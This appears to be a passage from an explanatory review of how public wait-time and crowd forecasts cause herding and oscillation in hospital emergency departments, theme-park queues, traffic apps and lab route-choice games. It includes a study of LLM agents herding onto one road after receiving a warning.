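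Imperfect predictions can also achieve this. With a linear regression or a neural network, average waits stayed within 4% of those under perfect prediction at every share. Four simpler methods did much worse. Two displayed averages of recent waits, one the wait of the last patient to see a doctor, and one the 95th percentile of waits over the past three hours, as Hong Kong's website does. With all four, waits fell at first and then rose as more patients used the display.

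Displaying the 95th percentile cut the average wait by 9%, to about 71 minutes, when 10% of walk-in patients used it. When all of them used it, the average wait was about 153 minutes, 96% longer than with no display. Zou and colleagues put the turning point at about 20% of walk-in patients, or about 14% of all patients. The nearest shares they simulated were 10% and 40%, so the turning point could be some way above or below 20%.

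The percentile does badly partly because it exaggerates the differences between departments. In the 2019 records that Park and colleagues used, semi-urgent patients waited 117 minutes on average, but their 95th percentile was 341 minutes, nearly three times as long. Suppose two departments have average waits of 60 and 90 minutes, and the display triples these to 180 and 270. The simulated users would travel up to an hour and a half further to save half an hour of waiting. The three-hour window also keeps the percentile high after a rush has ended.

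Like the waits, the prediction errors of the four simple methods fell at first and then rose. A hospital that tests such a method while few patients use the display may therefore overestimate how accurate the method will be when many do.

Frequent updates mattered less than accurate predictions. For the accurate methods, updating every five minutes worked almost as well as updating continuously. With updates every 30 minutes, waits rose slightly at high shares even when the neural network made the predictions. Updating the simple methods more often did not make them work well.

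With no users, the simulated average wait was within 1% of the wait in the records. That supports the model of the queues but doesn't test the results at high shares. In the model, patients are seen in order of arrival, whatever their urgency, and users have no loyalty to a particular hospital. Users who live in the same district, travel the same way and look at the same moment all choose the same department, so they can easily overwhelm it.

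### The same hospitals with less predictable patients

Park and colleagues simulated the same three departments with the choice model they fitted to real visits. Under that model, two users who see the same numbers may choose differently, and many still go to the nearest hospital. The researchers raised the share of users to 100% among non-urgent patients and, in proportion, to 65% among semi-urgent patients and 17% among urgent ones. About 53% of the patients in their study then used the display.

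Here too, waits fell at first and then rose. The preprint advises caution about promoting a display with a three-hour window beyond "roughly 20 to 30% of awareness". It uses "awareness" for both the share of non-urgent patients and the overall share. If the range refers to non-urgent patients, it is only about 11% to 16% overall.

Shortening the window to one hour reduced waits. The benefit was negligible at the current share of users but grew as the share rose. The best policy for Hong Kong therefore combines a shorter window with more users, but the preprint and the published version differ on how much this would achieve.

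| Version | Share of users | Window | Change in average wait | Change in patients leaving unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 15.8% | 1 hour | −1.4% | −11.5% |
| Published | 15.0% | 1 hour | −4.6% | −8.5% |

In the published version, Park and colleagues add that the hospitals could do even better by displaying a prediction based on current crowding, or the median wait instead of the 95th percentile.

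Zou and colleagues found a larger benefit, 9%, with a smaller share of users and an older number on the display. Their users react much more strongly because they treat every displayed minute as equal to a minute of travel. This stronger reaction probably explains both the larger benefit at low shares and the severe congestion at high ones. Both studies found that a slow display can do harm when many people use it, but the findings aren't independent, because both studies used the 2019 records and Huiyin Ouyang is an author of both.

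### Rounded waits at Disney World

For *The Impact of Queue Length Rounding and Delayed App Information* (2018), Nirenberg, Daw and Pender recorded the posted waits for 50 attractions at Walt Disney World about once a minute for three months. Almost all were multiples of five minutes. The Tower of Terror, a ride set in a haunted hotel with 13 floors, was an exception and displayed 13 minutes, never 15. On two days in November 2017, the waits at this ride and a nearby roller coaster rose and fell in turn.

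Nirenberg and colleagues simulated two such rides with 100 guests arriving per hour. Every guest saw a count of the people at each ride that was three or 30 minutes old and rounded up to a multiple of one or five. The queues swung back and forth, and the swings grew with longer delays and coarser rounding. The researchers conclude that either rounding or delay can cause swings.

Their runs support the claim about delay better than the claim about rounding. Rounding a number of people to a multiple of one doesn't change it, so only the delay could have caused the swings in those runs. If guests choose by the logit formula with q = 1, as in the two-site model described earlier, the critical delay at 100 arrivals per hour is about two minutes. Even the three-minute delay would then be long enough to cause swings without rounding.

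Rounding can still make them larger. When one queue passes a multiple of five, the displayed gap between the rides jumps from zero to five people, although the real gap may be only one person. With q = 1, more than 99% of arrivals join the shorter queue when the display shows a gap of five, compared with 73% when it shows a gap of one.

The simulation shows every guest the number, so it can't be used to find a safe share. The November data don't isolate the app's effect, because guests who can see a long queue at one ride may walk to the next without looking at their phones.

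### Drivers who share what they learn

A display may also depend on its users for data, as traffic apps do. Storch, Schröder and Timme (2021), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, modelled 1,000 commuters who choose between two roads every day. The second road always takes one unit of time. The first takes

(number of drivers / 700)<sup>4</sup>

so it is fast when quiet and slower than the second road when more than 700 people use it. Commuters without the app learn only from their own trips. App users give equal weight to their own experience and to an average of the travel times that all users report.

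The share of app users did not affect the average trip time when commuters only slightly preferred the faster road. When they strongly preferred it, the average trip time rose with the share.

Better information can't help much here because selfish drivers fill the first road until it is no faster than the second. This happens with 700 drivers on the first road, when both roads take one unit of time. The average trip would be shortest, at 0.63 units, with only about 468 drivers on the first road, but then each driver on the second road could save time by switching.

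Who benefits also depends on how many drivers use the app. When few do, they find free space on the first road before others, and people without the app end up on the second. When about 700 or more drivers use it, which is as many as the first road can hold, both groups have longer trips than if no one had the app.

The fast road can also end up empty in the model. If app users greatly outnumber the road's capacity, they may all abandon it after a jam. The app then receives no new reports from that road and keeps showing it as slow. Eventually a user or two tries it by chance and has a quick trip. In one run, about 70% of users switched to it the next day, which caused another jam and drove everybody away again. This cycle repeated every few hundred days.

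Storch and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion than the studies of Hong Kong, where a good display shortened waits. One reason is that people without the information behave differently in the two settings. In the simulation by Zou and colleagues, people without the display go to the nearest hospital however long its queue is, which leaves a large imbalance for users to correct. Commuters without the app avoid jams they have experienced, so the app has less to improve.

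### Volunteers who learn from experience

*Congestion Information and Efficiency* compared laboratory groups in which nobody, half the members or everybody could see past traffic. Informing everybody made early rounds less efficient, but in later rounds groups with some or all members informed did better than groups with none.

*Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025) describes the game in more detail. Groups of six chose repeatedly between two roads, and each player received a random sum minus the cost of the trip. The payoffs imply that a trip cost one point per driver on road A and two on road B. The best split is four drivers on A and two on B, which costs each driver four points. With three on each road, the average cost is 4.5 points. Because of the random sum, uninformed players couldn't work out from their own payoffs exactly how many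 others had chosen the same road.

Noussair and Qiao also simulated players who learn from past rounds. They varied how strongly these players react to past payoffs to find the lowest average cost at each level of information. Over 40 rounds, it was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half informed and 4.12 with everybody informed. Uninformed players crowded onto road A because they overestimated the cost of B when few people used it. Fully informed groups used A about as much as they should on average, but their use of it varied more from round to round, especially early on.

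The simulation also shows how the value of information depends on who else has it.

| Other players already informed | Most that a player could save per round by becoming informed |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1.5 points |
| 1 | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 0.02 points |
| 3 or more | nothing |

An app that helps its first users may therefore be worthless to later ones, even if its data are correct.

These results come from simulated players, and the volunteers behaved somewhat differently. In the working-paper version, Noussair and Qiao report that the number of informed members had only a mild effect on how often a group overreacted or underreacted to the last round. This fits models in which people rely on a few remembered rounds better than it fits models in which they adjust gradually.

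Other experiments found that information can raise travel costs. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), conditions on two roads varied unpredictably, and telling people about them before they left increased costs, as theory had predicted. The more often people changed roads, the less they earned. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested 12 groups of 12 people and found a similar loss when drivers received information on the way. In *Road traffic congestion and public information*, by contrast, volunteers chose when to leave, and publishing past departure rates did not affect how well they coordinated.

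### A warning to 50 AI agents

Some people may soon let software respond to crowd forecasts for them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested AI agents that used a large language model to make choices for a user. Fifty copies of a small GPT model chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent had a record of its own last five trips.

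| Daily message to all agents | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Agents that chose by tossing a coin would have averaged 60.8 minutes. Without a message, almost all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road. A typical split was 47 to 3, with trips of 95 minutes on the crowded road. An agent could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching alone, but few did. The warning was repeated every day and kept the other road almost empty, so the crowd it predicted never formed. When the researchers extended the simulation to round 100, all ten groups were still in this pattern.

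The researchers also varied the share of agents that received the warning, while the rest saw only yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. A few warned agents helped because they offset the others' tendency to choose the previously quieter road. About 70% of unwarned agents chose that road, compared with about 4% of warned agents. At these rates, agents would split evenly between the roads if 30% received the warning.

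#### Differences between models

The warning had much less effect on two other models, lengthening trips by about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither got stuck on one road. When the original model reasoned before answering, its trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning, compared with about 92 without reasoning. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

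The wording of the warning also mattered. Of two alternative versions, one left the original model just as stuck, while the other produced an average of 83 minutes. An operator therefore can't assume that agents will respond as they did in an earlier test if either the message or the agent version has changed.

#### Groups of people

Ezaki and colleagues also tested 240 people in 12 groups of 20, over 40 rounds, and paid them more for shorter trips. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in groups that saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 in groups that saw the tip and the warning. Choosing by coin toss would have given an average of 62.0 minutes in groups of this size. GPT agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

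Some people usually took the quieter road and others usually avoided it. These tendencies lasted from the first half of the session to the second, so people were not choosing at random. The tendencies nearly cancelled out, and on average 51% took the quieter road. The agents, by contrast, were so similar that their mistakes added up.

#### People and agents together

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20, all with the tip and the warning.

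| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The groups became less balanced as the agents' share rose. The share of players on a road differed from one half by an average of seven percentage points with five agents and 26 points with 15 agents. People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, 62% of people chose that road in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They could adapt without knowing how many agents there were. On average they guessed that 63% to 69% of the players were AI, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

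When 15 agents all take the same road, five people can't even out the traffic, but they can benefit from taking the empty road. If this happened outside the laboratory, the agents' mistakes would hurt the people who delegated the choice to them and benefit those who chose for themselves. The group average would not show this difference.

The game had only two roads, and players learned their travel times immediately. The researchers told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess the crowd. The all-human and all-agent groups played at different times and had different incentives.

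The mixed groups also have problems. Their composition was linked to the order of recruitment, and the researchers amended the study after seeing some early results. The link between imbalance and the number of agents has a p-value of 0.004, assuming the eight sets of groups were independent. Treating sets with shared recruitment periods as one raises it to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how the periods are defined. These are the lowest values the two checks could produce with so few independent sets, so they don't contradict the first result.

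### How diversity and experience change the limit

These results suggest that an operator needs to know how similar users' responses are, as well as how many people use the display. The museum example can show why. Suppose each user stays away once the forecast passes her personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly over a range of w visitors. One more visitor on the display then puts off a fraction 1/w of users. With 1,000 prospective visitors,

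b = 1,000 / w

The museum's b of 1.5 corresponds to a range of 667 visitors. As before, forecasts that repeat the last attendance settle only if the share of users is below 1/b.

| Range of users' limits (w) | Per-user sensitivity (b) | Forecasts settle if the share is |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 3 | below 33% |
| 667 | 1.5 | below 67% |
| 1,333 | 0.75 | at any level |

If users' ideas of "too busy" varied twice as much, all visitors could use the display without causing growing swings; if they varied half as much, only a third could. An app that decides for its users could greatly narrow the range by replacing many personal thresholds with one rule. A museum could then see growing swings even if the number of people using its forecast had not changed.

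An operator could try to restore some diversity by giving different people different information, as in the groups where half the drivers knew about past traffic or a quarter of the agents received a warning. A simpler method is to let users set their own crowd limit in the app. This doesn't withhold information from anyone, but it helps only if people choose different limits.

Experience can also change the response. Zou and colleagues assume that patients keep following the display however often it has sent them to a longer queue. Real patients might stop trusting it, which would reduce the harm at high shares. The laboratory results partly support this, since informing everybody did harm only in the early rounds.

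But those volunteers played many rounds in a single session, while Park and colleagues report a median of two emergency visits a year. A commuter can learn within weeks that an app sends everybody to the same road, but a patient may take years to learn that a wait-time website sends everybody to the same hospital, and a tourist may never return. The early rounds of an experiment are therefore probably a better guide than the later ones for hospitals and tourist sites.
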